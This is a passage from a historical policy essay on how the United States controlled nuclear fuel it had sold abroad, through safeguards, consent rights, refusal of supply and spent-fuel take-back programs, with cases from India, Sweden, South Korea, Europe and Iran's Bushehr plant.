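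Congress was worried about the spread of weapons. Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee, who chaired the Tarapur hearing, said his committee had followed the negotiations closely, especially on safeguards. When he and Ramey introduced the agreement, they discussed who would inspect the station and under what rules, but neither suggested leasing the fuel to India instead of selling it.

The Act nevertheless answered the objection. It changed the purpose of the 1954 law to government control of special nuclear material "whether owned by the Government or others". Section 20 stated that nothing in the Act reduced the AEC's authority to control exported material through government guarantees and safeguards. At the signing, Johnson said more generally that the government would keep the control it needed to meet its responsibilities abroad and at home.

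This answer was convincing within the United States. A company still needed a licence to own, transfer or export nuclear material, and the U.S. Code still allows the government to recapture licensed material in a war or national emergency. The AEC could also requisition privately owned material if it paid compensation, so it did not need title to take fuel from an American company.

The AEC had less control abroad. Section 20 preserved its authority to demand promises and inspections as a condition of supply, but the AEC still depended on foreign governments to keep those promises, as it had under the leases.

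## Control after title had passed: inspection, consent and refusal of supply

The United States relied on inspectors to detect misuse of fuel it had sold, and on a contractual right to approve the most dangerous things a buyer could do with the fuel. It could also refuse to supply more.

### Inspection in place of ownership

The first inspectors were American. By October 1960, American safeguards covered 62 facilities in 23 countries. These facilities held more than 20,000 kilograms of uranium fuel and 365 tons of heavy water, according to a progress report that Lay circulated that autumn.

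American officials wanted to hand this work to the IAEA, whose board provisionally approved an inspection system in April 1960. The system covered only reactors of up to 100 megawatts thermal and left out reprocessing plants. India and the Soviet bloc opposed it at the agency's general conference that September, but members backed it by more than two to one. To show that inspection did not infringe national sovereignty, the United States offered to let the IAEA inspect four American reactors. Eight countries said they would discuss having the agency take over safeguards from the United States.

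Early safeguards, like those in Israel's 1955 agreement, did not cover a reactor that a country built and fueled without outside help. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, required members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use, whoever had supplied it. No lease had given the AEC such wide access, since a lessor has no claim on uranium it does not own. But members can leave the treaty on three months' notice, and India never joined.

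Inspectors compare the operator's accounts with their own counts and measurements, and use seals and cameras between visits. At most power reactors, this is largely a matter of counting fuel assemblies, which arrive and leave intact. At a reprocessing plant, inspectors have to measure plutonium in solution. A plant that processed 800 tons of spent fuel a year, containing 1 percent plutonium, would separate 8,000 kilograms of plutonium. A measurement error of 1 percent would amount to 80 kilograms, enough for 13 bombs like the one used on Nagasaki.

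American officials disagreed about how much the inspections proved. The IAEA reported that none of the 41 states it had inspected in 1976 had diverted a significant quantity of material, and the State Department accepted this. *Executive Branch Views on International Safeguards and Reprocessing Questions* (Shea, 1978) reported that the NRC's safeguards staff thought the IAEA lacked the measurements to support its conclusion, and that the United States was not getting enough current information to judge any particular country. The State Department acknowledged that most of the IAEA's experience was with research reactors and ordinary power reactors, and that fuel factories and reprocessing plants would be considerably harder to inspect.

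### Consent rights and the accounts behind them

Inspectors could not reliably monitor separated plutonium, so it helped suppliers to have a say in whether anyone separated it. American agreements require the buyer to get American approval before enriching or reprocessing American material (Carnegie Endowment, 2015). The same rule covers material from other countries if the buyer uses it in an American-supplied facility. A country that burns Australian uranium in an American-supplied reactor therefore needs American permission to reprocess it.

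The nuclear trade calls such a condition an obligation. Suppose a country buys 20 tons of American reactor fuel, and the spent fuel contains 200 kilograms of plutonium. The country owns all the plutonium but needs American approval to separate it or to send the spent fuel abroad for separation. The obligation remains on the plutonium after separation. If only 40 percent of the uranium in the fuel had been American, and the reactor itself carried no American obligation, the usual accounting rule would attach the obligation to 40 percent of the plutonium, or 80 kilograms.

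The accounts track quantities rather than particular batches. If a plant mixes 60 tons of American-obligated uranium with 40 tons of the same kind that carry no obligation, it must afterwards treat 60 tons of the mixture as American-obligated. Japan's 1970 lease divided the ownership of blended uranium in much the same way. Japan could end American title by paying for the uranium, but it could not end an obligation by paying.

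Companies can also exchange obligations on paper without moving any uranium. *Declared Origin of Nuclear Materials* (Dircks, 1979) presented the NRC with a staff study of these "origin swaps". The staff were not worried about swaps of identical material, since an equal amount stayed under American control. They were less sure about exchanges of different materials, such as natural for enriched uranium or spent fuel for plutonium. The main suppliers had no agreed rules for such exchanges, and the staff wanted to find out whether anyone was making them.

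The staff also described a loophole in the system. A country with 100 kilograms of its own highly enriched uranium might need that amount for a research reactor. It could buy 100 kilograms from the United States for the reactor and put its own uranium into weapons. The American accounts would balance, and the country would have broken no promise about the American material. The staff noted that one remedy was to stop all exports to that country. A lease would have left the same loophole, because leased uranium would also have freed the country's own stock for weapons.

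Consent rights could still give the United States considerable influence over fuel it had sold. In late 1977 it had requests from Spain, Switzerland and Sweden to send spent fuel to Britain for storage and eventual reprocessing. President Jimmy Carter, who wanted to discourage the use of plutonium, had decided to approve such requests only on "a clear showing of need". The United States also demanded a veto over where the separated plutonium went.

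The Spanish and Swiss operators had such a need, because their national rules required each reactor's storage pool to have room for the whole core and the pools were filling up. Louis Nosenzo, a State Department official, recommended approving their shipments of 22 and 27 fuel assemblies while urging both countries to enlarge their pools. He wanted to delay Sweden's request for 97 assemblies because the Swedish pool would have enough room until September 1978.

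Swedish law required power companies to show a sound plan for their spent fuel. Nosenzo thought that an American refusal would very likely shut down existing Swedish reactors. The Swedish government announced that, in deference to American policy, it would not license further exports for reprocessing while an international study of the issue was under way, unless it had compelling reasons. The United States thus helped to change Swedish policy without owning the fuel, but Sweden was a friendly country that wanted to cooperate and still needed American supplies.

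### CIRUS and the meaning of "peaceful"

India was a much harder test of these controls. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply it with CIRUS, a 40-megawatt research reactor at Trombay, near Bombay. The United States sold India about 21 tons of heavy water for the reactor. India promised both countries to use the reactor and heavy water only for peaceful purposes, but neither contract provided for inspections.

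CIRUS began operating in 1960. It ran on natural uranium, some of which India produced itself, so the American limits on enrichment and on quantities of U-235 did not apply. At full operation it could make roughly 10 kilograms of plutonium a year. From the mid-1960s India could separate the plutonium at its own plant in Trombay, without returning fuel to the United States or asking for American consent.

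In November 1970 the United States told the Indian government that it would regard using plutonium from CIRUS in any nuclear explosive as a breach of the heavy-water contract. India did not accept this interpretation. On 18 May 1974 it exploded a device made with plutonium from CIRUS. India called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion, of a kind that might be useful for mining or moving earth, and therefore consistent with its promise.

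Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days of India's 1974 nuclear test. The United States responded more mildly and continued to supply fuel for Tarapur after India promised not to use that fuel in explosives. The State Department at first told Congress that American heavy water had not been involved in the test, and corrected this only in 1976.

If the United States had leased the heavy water instead of selling it, it could have demanded it back in 1970, when India rejected its interpretation of the word "peaceful". Removing the heavy water would have stopped the reactor, at least for a time, but India had custody of it and could have refused to return it. India had also been making its own heavy water since the early 1960s and could eventually have replaced the American supply. A lease of the heavy water would not have given the United States title to the plutonium unless the contract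 said so. Regular inspections and a precise ban on explosives would have addressed the problem more directly, and the United States could have put both in a contract of sale.

### The Act of 1978

Congress tried to close these gaps in the *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978*. Under the U.S. Code, new agreements had to rule out the use of American supplies, or material made with them, in "any nuclear explosive device", so India's distinction between peaceful and military explosions would no longer apply. A country without nuclear weapons had to accept IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities, and safeguards on American supplies had to continue even after the agreement ended.

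New agreements also had to give the United States a right to approve enrichment, reprocessing, transfers to other countries, and the places where a buyer stored plutonium, uranium-233 or highly enriched uranium. Before 1978, some agreements contained such rights, some contained weaker versions, and others had none.

Congress made some of these approvals difficult to obtain. Before approving any reprocessing, the secretary of energy needed the agreement of the secretary of state and had to report to two congressional committees. For a plant that had not handled power-reactor fuel before the Act, both secretaries had to conclude that reprocessing would not significantly increase the risk of proliferation. They had to give foremost consideration to "timely warning", meaning whether the United States would learn of a diversion well before the country could turn the material into a bomb. This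 test was hard to meet for separated plutonium, because a prepared government might put it into a weapon within weeks. The Act did not permanently prohibit the reprocessing of American fuel owned by a foreign country.

Congress also wanted better terms for fuel it had already allowed the government to sell, so it told the president to renegotiate existing agreements. Before licensing new fuel exports, it required the NRC to find that IAEA safeguards and the ban on explosive use also covered material previously exported under the agreement, as the U.S. Code (2023) still provides. A buyer that needed new fuel therefore had a reason to accept tighter control over fuel it already owned.

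Euratom was too important a customer to cut off quickly. The Act gave groups of nations that agreed to negotiate up to two years to accept American consent rights, and the president could then extend this exemption a year at a time. Presidents kept extending Euratom's exemption until a new agreement took effect in 1996.

The Act also introduced the right to demand the return of supplied items. This resembled the return clause in a lease but differed from it in several respects:

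| | Return clause in a research-fuel lease | Right of return after 1978 |
|---|---|---|
| When it applied | On an agreed date, or earlier if the lease ended | After a nuclear explosion or the end of IAEA safeguards |
| What it covered | The leased material | Supplied material and equipment, and the plutonium or other special nuclear material made with them |
| Who owned the material | Usually the United States | Usually the buyer |

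The new right of return was broader, since it could apply to an entire reactor and everything made in it, but a supplier could invoke it only much later. A country could clearly breach its agreement by reprocessing fuel without permission and still not trigger the minimum right required by statute. By the time the country exploded a device, some of the plutonium would be gone. A supplier could take back leased fuel before a crisis began.

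A lessee had to pay for missing fuel, but under its 2008 agreement with India, the United States would have to pay fair market value for anything it took back.

### The fuel for Tarapur

The Act soon brought the United States into conflict with India over Tarapur. Under the 1963 agreement, India was to use only American enriched uranium at the station. IAEA inspectors checked Tarapur, but India refused to accept inspection of all its nuclear facilities. Under the Act, it had until March 1980 to accept this or lose American fuel.

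India argued that the United States had made a binding commitment and could not change the terms by passing a law. If the Americans stopped supplying fuel, India would consider itself free of its own promises about Tarapur. American supporters of a cutoff replied that continuing to supply a country that had exploded a nuclear device would make the new law meaningless.

In May 1980 the NRC unanimously refused to license the export of about 38 tons of fuel to India. President Carter overruled it in June, partly because he feared losing safeguards and consent rights over the American fuel already there. Congress could block the shipments only if both houses voted against them. The House voted against them by 298 to 98, but the Senate allowed them by 48 to 46.

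In 1982 the United States and India agreed that France would take over supplying fuel to the station, which would stay under IAEA safeguards. This let the United States obey its own law without giving India an excuse to end inspections. France stopped in 1993, after it too decided to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities. China supplied fuel in the mid-1990s, and Russia did from 2001 despite American objections.

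These substitutes kept Tarapur running, so India did not have to open its other facilities to inspection. The refusal showed that the United States was willing to lose a customer to enforce its policy, which may have influenced other governments. But the United States lost much of its bargaining power with India, and India did not change its position on inspections.

The dispute over the spent fuel lasted longer. The 1963 agreement allowed India to reprocess it at home if both governments determined that safeguards would be effective at the plant. India said its plant met this condition, but the United States would not join in the determination. It did not take the fuel back either, so India had to store it.

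When the agreement expired in 1993, India said that American rights over the fuel had expired with it, while the United States maintained that they continued. India voluntarily kept the fuel under IAEA safeguards, but the two governments did not settle the legal question. A lease would have made ownership of the fuel clearer, but it would also have strengthened the case that the United States should collect it, as with the Elk River fuel in Italy.

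### The order book closes

The threat to withhold fuel depended on buyers having few alternatives. In fiscal year 1974 foreign customers still paid the AEC $381 million for enrichment, but the agency was running out of capacity. To plan production, it introduced contracts in 1973 that lasted at least ten years and that customers had to sign eight years before the first delivery. Customers needing their first fuel between July 1978 and June 1982 had until 30 June 1974 to sign.

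The deadline produced a rush for contracts. GAO reported to the House Committee on Foreign Affairs in 1975 that the AEC's plants could support about 290,000 megawatts of nuclear power, or 320,000 if the AEC changed how it ran them. By the end of June 1974 the AEC had signed contracts for 273,000 megawatts and had requests for another 91,000. The total of 364,000 exceeded the higher estimate by 44,000.

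The AEC had suspended the signing of enrichment contracts on 9 June. It made exceptions for reactors in Egypt, Israel and Iran because of promises President Richard Nixon had made during his Middle East diplomacy. On 6 August it announced how it would divide the remaining capacity. All 15 American requests and 33 of the 78 foreign ones would receive standard contracts. The other 45 foreign requests would receive contracts that depended on American regulators approving the use of recycled plutonium as reactor fuel. The AEC then stopped offering long-term enrichment contracts.

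A strict first-come, first-served rule would have given Japan 25 standard contracts for its 27 requests but Western Europe only one for its 33. After consulting the State Department, the AEC moved five contracts from Japan to France, West Germany and Spain, and a sixth to Puerto Rico. Nixon promised that the United States would in any event supply the customers who held conditional contracts. But the AEC had no firm commitment from any private company to build another enrichment plant, and its reserve stock could cover a shortage only temporarily.

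Foreign governments had begun to organize competing suppliers before the order book closed. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to form Urenco in 1970, and France and its partners set up Eurodif in 1973. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *AEC Omnibus Legislation* (1974) records AEC officials telling Congress in April 1974, also before the closure, that they expected "sharp competition" from both groups and continued Soviet sales. They thought the United States might supply only about half of Euratom's market over the next 14 or 15 years. Montange, who had advised clients in the uranium industry, argues that closing the order book forced foreign governments to develop competing plants, but the timing does not support that as a full explanation.

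GAO found that European power companies had shown little interest in the new American contracts as late as March 1974. They wanted to be free to buy from Eurodif or Urenco once their plants were ready. The Soviet Union was also offering slightly lower prices and more flexible terms. The Europeans returned to the AEC in June, partly because Urenco was running late and the oil crisis had led them to plan for more nuclear power. Some then received only conditional contracts, which gave them another reason to finish their own plants.

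The closure probably had more influence on countries that had not yet chosen a supplier. Brazil had ordered an American reactor, but the AEC offered it only conditional contracts for the next two. In June 1975 Brazil signed an agreement with West Germany for reactors and for enrichment and reprocessing technology. The American decision was not the only cause, because Brazil also had other reasons for wanting an independent nuclear industry. Iran received two provisional American contracts and conditional offers for six other reactors, and also bought a share in Eurodif.

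GAO concluded only that the closure "may have further encouraged" foreign suppliers and that the United States might lose the influence it had as the dominant seller. The evidence supports this cautious conclusion. The AEC had closed its order book because it lacked capacity, not to punish anyone for breaking nuclear rules. But a power company that could not get fuel would suffer the same loss either way, so both kinds of refusal gave it a reason to look for other suppliers.

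The shortage was largely imaginary. Power companies had reserved enrichment for reactors they later delayed or canceled, and many soon asked to leave their contracts. By 1985 the non-Communist countries could produce 41.5 million separative work units a year but needed only about 22 million. The United States had roughly three-quarters of the excess capacity. With so much enrichment for sale, a threat to withhold American supplies had become much less effective.

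### South Korea's request for consent

Consent rights can remain important even when a country can buy fuel elsewhere. South Korea has long wanted permission to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel. It argues that reprocessing would help it manage nuclear waste and that enrichment would let it supply fuel for the reactors it exports, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Supports South Korean Enrichment, Reprocessing*. The United States repeatedly refused because the same technologies can produce material for weapons.

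As a compromise, the 2015 agreement between the United States and South Korea allowed South Korea to enrich American-supplied uranium to less than 20 percent if both governments agreed in writing through a joint commission. In practice, this left the decision with Washington, and Nuclear Engineering International's *Korea presses US for expanded nuclear fuel rights* reports no progress over the following decade.

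American policy changed in November 2025, when a White House fact sheet said the United States "supports the process that will lead to" civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United States pledges support for enrichment, reprocessing, and naval reactors* (2025) reproduces this wording. The United States promised to support a process but did not give the consent itself. In a letter to President Donald Trump, published by the senator's office, Senator Markey objected that the promise reversed a long-standing bipartisan policy against spreading these technologies.

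Reuters' *US, South Korea discuss nuclear cooperation in security talks* (2026) reported that the two governments held their first talks on 2 and 3 June 2026. In July, The Korea Times' *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) complained that Washington was willing to let Saudi Arabia pursue enrichment while restricting South Korea, an ally.

*Seoul's deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington* (Ji, 2026) reports that the talks had effectively stalled by November. The 2025 deal also included $350 billion of South Korean investment, and South Korea's National Security Office acknowledged that delays to those projects were holding up the security discussions. The commitments are not legally conditional on one another, but the United States can withhold its consent while it waits for the investment. South Korea would remain under this control even if it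 bought new fuel elsewhere, because the American obligation covers the fuel it has already used and any fuel it burns in American-supplied reactors.

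## How take-back lapsed, returned and survives elsewhere

After 1964 the United States mostly sold research-reactor fuel, but it kept taking the spent fuel back under the Off-Site Fuels Policy. Operators shipped the fuel to the United States, where the AEC and later the Department of Energy stored and then reprocessed it. Leases had required operators to return their fuel, but those that bought it generally returned it because this was the cheapest and simplest way to get rid of it.

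### A cheap service for reactor operators

The United States began accepting highly enriched spent fuel from abroad in 1958 (Galan and Jackson, 2019, *History of the U.S. Origin Program and its Current End State*). Over the next thirty years it took back just over 8 tons of uranium, mostly from Euratom countries (Chacey, Zeitoun and Saris, *Status of the United States Foreign Research Reactor Spent Nuclear Fuel Program*).

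GAO audited the policy in 1994, after it had lapsed. Operators had paid $1,000 per kilogram of spent fuel and received credits toward new highly enriched fuel. The Department of Energy could charge so little because its Savannah River Site in South Carolina already reprocessed fuel for the nuclear weapons program, so a few foreign shipments added little to the cost.

The credits rewarded operators for continuing to use highly enriched uranium, which the United States came to oppose. In 1978 the government started a program to convert research reactors to low-enriched fuel. Conversion was expensive, and the new fuel often cost more and made a reactor less useful for experiments. From the start, foreign operators said they would convert only if the United States kept taking their spent fuel. In 1986 the department extended the take-back policy to low-enriched fuel, so that operators could convert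 and still return their spent fuel.

### Why acceptance stopped

The policy expired at the end of 1988 for highly enriched fuel and at the end of 1992 for low-enriched fuel. The department had concluded that it could not renew the policy before studying the environmental effects, as American law requires for major federal decisions. It had not decided that the fuel should stay abroad.

In February 1991 the department published an assessment that proposed a finding of "no significant impact", which would have allowed it to resume shipments. Environmental groups objected, and many members of the public asked for a full environmental impact statement, which takes much longer to prepare. According to GAO, a department official said that nobody followed up on the assessment until April 1992.

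By then the United States was giving up reprocessing. The department announced in April 1992 that it would phase out the reprocessing of spent fuel. In July President George H. W. Bush ended the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons, and in December the energy secretary announced the permanent closure of the reprocessing plant at Hanford, according to the Congressional Research Service. These decisions came too late to explain the 1988 lapse, but they made the policy harder to renew. With no reprocessing, the department would have to store foreign fuel until the United States opened a permanent repository for nuclear waste.

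GAO estimated that about 75 tons of foreign fuel were eligible for return, which would have added less than 0.1 percent to the 96,000 tons of American spent fuel that the department expected to need disposal by 2020. But the foreign fuel would travel through particular ports and stay at particular sites, whose residents had little to gain from accepting it.

About 900 people attended 17 public hearings in 1995, according to the Department of Energy's *Record of Decision for the Final Environmental Impact Statement* (1996). They and others who wrote in worried about sunken casks, fires on ships and terrorism. Some asked why the United States should accept waste from rich allies that seemed able to manage it themselves. The department's analysis gave this objection some support, finding that all the options carried very small risks but that reprocessing the fuel overseas would affect the American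 environment less than importing it. The department still chose to import the fuel, for the sake of nonproliferation.

### What the gap did to reactor conversion

A research reactor usually has little room for spent fuel. When its storage pool fills, the operator has to ship fuel away, build more storage or shut down. By 1994, eleven reactors in Europe and Australia had asked the United States to take 970 fuel elements by the end of 1995. American officials visited them and concluded that nine reactors needed to ship out 359 elements to avoid reprocessing or a shutdown.

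The only plant then available for reprocessing such fuel was at Dounreay in Scotland, and it accepted only highly enriched fuel. After 1992, operators that had converted to low-enriched fuel therefore could not send their new spent fuel to Dounreay or the United States. Operators that had refused to convert could still use Dounreay, so the lapse had reversed the incentive to convert.

According to GAO, the director of the BR2 reactor at Mol in Belgium told the Department of Energy in September 1993 that regulators would shut the reactor down unless 144 spent elements left its overloaded pool by the end of the year. He was negotiating a reprocessing contract with Dounreay but said he would reconsider if the department guaranteed by 1 October that it would take the fuel. The department did not reply, and Belgium signed the contract.

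On 26 October the energy secretary invoked emergency provisions to accept the 144 elements before the environmental assessment was complete. The department offered a reduced price and up to $600,000 toward canceling the Dounreay contract, but the Belgians kept the contract. Department officials blamed British political pressure. The director warned that Belgium might lose faith in the American return program if no shipment took place in 1994.

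A German operator sent 132 elements to Dounreay that autumn. German law required a firm plan for spent fuel, and reactor operators had satisfied regulators by pointing to the American practice of taking it back. After years without a renewal, they could no longer rely on this. The operator offered to sell the department the 16 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that Dounreay would recover. The department at first declined because of its budget but later reconsidered.

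After the United States withdrew its offer to collect this fuel, two operators that might otherwise have shipped theirs to South Carolina had it reprocessed, which separated uranium that could be used in weapons. The United States had no right to stop them, because Euratom was still exempt from American consent rights. The offer had been the best American control over the fuel.

The evidence that the gap harmed conversion itself is weaker. GAO reported that operators were questioning why they should stay in the program, and department officials acknowledged that some might return to highly enriched fuel, possibly from Russia. But GAO named no reactor that had done so. Of the twelve larger reactors it listed as fully converted, nine finished converting in 1990 or later, after the United States had stopped accepting highly enriched fuel. The United States still accepted low-enriched fuel until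 the end of 1992, which may explain why these projects continued.

The American position was also awkward because the department still leased highly enriched fuel to 35 university reactors at home. Only five had converted. Eight more planned to, but the department asked them to wait so it could save storage space at Savannah River for foreign fuel.

### The program of 1996

The department twice accepted limited amounts of fuel as "urgent relief" after completing a short environmental assessment in April 1994. It announced a full program on 13 May 1996. The program covered up to 19.2 tons of uranium in about 22,700 fuel elements from 41 countries, plus 0.6 tons of material irradiated in reactors to make medical isotopes.

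The uranium had to have been enriched in the United States, but the operator could have either leased or bought it. The department accepted only aluminum-based elements and TRIGA rods, which excluded the Elk River fuel in Italy.

The department used the program to press operators to convert their reactors to low-enriched fuel. An operator that could convert had to agree to do so before the United States would take any of its fuel. Reactors that were closing, had fuel for their whole lifetime or had no suitable low-enriched fuel could also take part. Each operator normally had to send all its highly enriched fuel before any low-enriched fuel. The department excluded reactors that started up after the program began, so that new operators would not count on the United States to solve their waste problem.

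It also required the fuel to leave the reactor by May 2006 and reach the United States by May 2009, which gave the last elements three years to cool. The department said it did "not seek to indefinitely accept" foreign fuel. It considered a five-year program but thought operators would need longer to make other arrangements and might otherwise refuse to convert. It rejected an indefinite program because other countries would then have little reason to arrange their own disposal.

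#### Fees for rich and poor countries

The Department of Energy published the fees two weeks later in *Establishment of the Fee Policy* (1996). Operators in high-income countries would pay up to $4,500 a kilogram for highly enriched or TRIGA fuel and up to $3,750 for low-enriched aluminum-based fuel. They would also pay to prepare and ship it. The United States would cover all of these costs for other countries.

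The fee applied to the total weight of the fuel element, which was mostly metal other than uranium. *Foreign Research Reactor Irradiated Nuclear Fuel Inventories Containing HEU and LEU* (Matos, 1994), the inventory behind the program, estimated that the highly enriched aluminum-based elements would weigh about 54.9 tons by 2006 and had originally contained about 4.5 tons of uranium. At the maximum fee, an operator would therefore pay about $55,000 for each kilogram of uranium originally in the elements.

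GAO warned in 1994 that operators would look for alternatives if the price of returning fuel was too high. The department had to set a fee that recovered some of its costs but did not make reprocessing more attractive. Free returns for poorer countries were relatively affordable because these countries accounted for only about 14 percent of the estimated total weight of fuel. Charging them the full cost would have kept many of them from taking part and left highly enriched uranium in those countries.

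#### When title passed back

The United States originally planned to take title to the fuel when it came off a ship at an American port or crossed the Canadian border by truck. The department saw no advantage in owning the fuel sooner, since it might then be liable for an accident abroad or at sea.

This rule lasted ten weeks. The Department of Energy wanted to carry fuel from several South American countries on one ship, and Chile, Brazil and Colombia asked who would pay if one country's fuel caused damage in another's territory. No shipowner seemed willing to take the cargo without coverage under the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accident liability. Outside the United States, the Act covered only US-owned material. The department's *Revision to the Record of Decision for the Final Environmental Impact Statement* (1996) therefore allowed the department to take title to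 fuel from poorer countries as early as the reactor gate.

Insurance later became a problem for rich countries too. Small university reactors faced about $50,000 in additional premiums per shipment, and one operator refused to take part without reimbursement. The Department of Energy's *Revised Record of Decision for the Environmental Impact Statement* (2008) extended the option of early title to all countries. The United States now took ownership so that the fuel could be shipped, whereas under the leases of the 1950s it had demanded fuel back because it already owned it.

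#### Courts, ports and states

South Carolina sued to keep the fuel out. Chacey and colleagues report that the court denied a preliminary injunction and later found the environmental impact statement adequate. The first shipment arrived in September 1996 with eight casks from Germany, Sweden, Switzerland, Chile and Colombia.

The department made several concessions to local communities. It used military ports at Charleston in South Carolina and Concord in California, put up to eight casks on a ship to reduce the number of voyages, and offered to cover the extra costs of local emergency services. It also promised to keep the fuel "road ready", so it could leave for a repository as soon as one opened.

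Idaho, which received the TRIGA fuel, already had a court settlement with the Energy Department that limited such shipments to 61 before the end of 2000. The department had to notify the governor before sending any, and the energy secretary had to certify that national security and nonproliferation required them. A foreign operator with a federal contract could therefore still depend on the federal government's agreement with a state.

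### How much came back

By November 2004 the United States had received roughly 7,900 fuel elements, only about 35 percent of what it had expected. The Department of Energy's *Revision of the Record of Decision for a Nuclear Weapons Nonproliferation Policy* (2004) gave three reasons: some reactors had used their fuel more slowly than expected, some countries had made other arrangements for it, and the development of new low-enriched fuels was running late. The department extended both deadlines by ten years, to May 2016 for removing fuel from reactors and May 2019 for delivering it. It also exempted a new Australian reactor, which was replacing an older one, from its rule against new reactors.

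The last shipment under the original program came from McMaster University in Canada in April 2019. By then 31 countries and Taiwan had returned 10,606 elements in 212 shipments, according to Galan and Jackson. The elements returned were about 47 percent of the 1996 estimate, even though the department had extended the program by ten years and, in 2009, added some fuel that the original program excluded.

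The other 53 percent included expected spent fuel that was never produced and fuel that went to other countries. Matos had assumed that most reactors would keep running and had counted the fuel inside them in case they closed. The estimate also included Iran, one of the 41 eligible countries, which had not returned its American highly enriched uranium by 2011 even though the United States was willing to receive it.

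Since May 2019 the United States has considered returns only case by case, under an exemption policy that runs until May 2029. An operator has the best chance of an exemption if it is closing or converting a reactor that uses highly enriched uranium, if the return would remove a significant amount of weapons-usable material, or if something beyond its control made it miss the old deadline. Officials also consider whether the United States has room to store the fuel and a way to dispose of it.

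An exemption may not be enough to get fuel returned. Galan and Jackson reported in 2019 that the Idaho laboratory could not receive TRIGA fuel and might be unable to for the foreseeable future. The department was still reviewing what to do permanently with the fuel it had already accepted.

### Why power-reactor fuel was different

The United States never ran a comparable program for power reactors, which produce much more spent fuel. The AEC estimated in 1973 that a typical 1,000-megawatt reactor would use about 27 tons of uranium a year. At that rate, it would discharge as much uranium in less than nine months as the 1996 program was meant to accept from 41 countries in 13 years.

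Taking back power reactor fuel would also have been expensive. In 1994 the Department of Energy's preliminary estimate for accepting, storing and disposing of research reactor fuel was $3,500 a kilogram. At that rate, taking back the fuel from a single power reactor would cost about $95 million a year. The actual cost would probably be lower because power reactor fuel is more uniform and comes in larger quantities, but a supplier with dozens of foreign customers would still pay a great deal.

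The United States also had nowhere to process the fuel. The Congressional Research Service describes how the private reprocessing industry collapsed. General Electric abandoned its plant at Morris, Illinois, in 1972. The West Valley plant in New York stopped work that year and never reopened. President Carter refused federal support for a plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, in 1977. President Reagan lifted the ban on commercial reprocessing in 1981, but Barnwell's owner had concluded the business could not pay for itself.

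The political case for taking back power fuel was also harder to make. The department could tell South Carolina that every shipment of research fuel helped remove bomb-grade uranium from civilian use. That argument did not apply to power fuel, which was low-enriched when fresh. Spent power fuel did contain plutonium, but removing it would have required Americans to accept thousands of tons of foreign waste while the country had no permanent place for its own.

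### The Soviet and Russian practice

The Soviet Union supplied power reactors and fuel to its Eastern European allies and to Finland, and generally required them to return the spent fuel after it had cooled. It kept the plutonium and the waste. It could take the fuel back partly because it had a large reprocessing industry and did not have to win over the public near its plants.

The practice partly broke down in the 1990s. Russia raised its prices and restricted imports of nuclear waste, while some former customers began storing their spent fuel at home. Finland banned exports of its nuclear waste and sent its last spent fuel to Russia in 1996. Others, including Ukraine and Bulgaria, continued to send spent fuel. In 2001 Russia changed its law to make importing spent fuel easier, partly to earn money.

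Russia could now offer to lease fuel to foreign customers and keep the waste, as the environmental group Bellona noted in the early 2000s. Its competitors Britain and France also reprocessed foreign fuel, but they sent the waste back to the customer. For a small country with one or two reactors, the Russian scheme could remove the need to build a repository.

Russia also has some spare reprocessing capacity. Its RT-1 plant at Mayak can nominally process 400 tons a year but has historically handled about 110 to 130 tons, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Spent fuel reprocessing at Mayak in 2024* (2025). Russia can store returned fuel without reprocessing it, so a backlog at Mayak would not by itself prevent a return.

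### The Bushehr agreement

Iran's power station at Bushehr is the most closely watched example of the Russian practice. Russia agreed in 1995 to finish the 1,000-megawatt reactor, which a German company had abandoned after the 1979 revolution. The United States opposed the project. Kucia reports in *Russia, Iran Finalize Spent Fuel Agreement* that Russia promised Washington it would take back the spent fuel, but the original construction contracts did not include this commitment.

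Iran had little reason to agree to return the spent fuel for free. It held out for payment, which delayed the agreement by two years, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Iran*. This suggests that Iran expected to own the spent fuel and be able to sell it. Russia's nuclear ministry replied that it would not supply any fuel until Iran signed a return agreement, according to Bellona. Russia had not yet delivered the fuel, so it could make this demand without having to recover anything.

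In February 2005, Russia and Iran signed an agreement under which Russia would supply fuel for ten years and Iran would return it after use for storage at Zheleznogorsk in Siberia. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran, Russia Reach Nuclear Agreement*, one Russian expert said the fuel would have to cool for two years before its return, while other Russian officials had told the Americans three to five. During that time, the plutonium in the used fuel would remain in Iran. The Arms Control Association's *Bushehr Fuel Loading Commences* reports that Washington nevertheless dropped its opposition to the reactor in 2005 because of the return agreement.

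The reactor joined the electricity grid in 2011. In 2014 Russia agreed to build up to eight more units in Iran, supply their fuel for as long as they ran, and take all of it back. A spokesman for Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, said the 2005 protocol had ended worries that Iran might learn to extract plutonium from the Bushehr fuel (TASS, *Returning spent nuclear fuel to Russia from Iran envisaged in agreements*, April 2015).

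But the fuel seems to have stayed in Iran. In March 2026 Rosatom's chief executive, Alexey Likhachev, said the plant held 72 tons of fuel in its reactor and 210 tons of spent fuel, according to TASS's *Rosatom Chief's statements on situation around Bushehr Nuclear Power Plant*. The Moscow Times' *Another Russia-Linked Nuclear Power Plant Is at Risk From War* (2026) calculates that such a reactor would have discharged about 210 tons since 2011, and infers that little or none has gone back.

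Cooling time does not fully explain the delay. If the 210 tons built up evenly over 15 years, the reactor discharged about 14 tons a year. Even if every element had to cool for five years, about 140 tons could have left Iran by early 2026. It is unclear whether Iran, Russia or both caused the delay. The agreement gave Russia a right to the fuel and a duty to accept it, but apparently neither government insisted on its return.

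A shipment became much harder when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Projectiles struck the plant's grounds at least three times in March. Rosatom had 639 people there at the start of March and planned to leave only about 50 volunteers after an evacuation in April, according to The Moscow Times' *Rosatom Prepares Final Staff Evacuation From Bushehr Nuclear Plant* (2026). In May, Likhachev said that Iran owned and operated the first unit and that Rosatom would keep supplying its fuel, according to TASS's *Rosatom to fulfill all obligations to supply spare parts, fuel*. Sputnik's *Rosatom Returns 135 Personnel to Bushehr Nuclear Power Plant in Iran* (2026) reported that 135 Rosatom staff had returned by 11 October.

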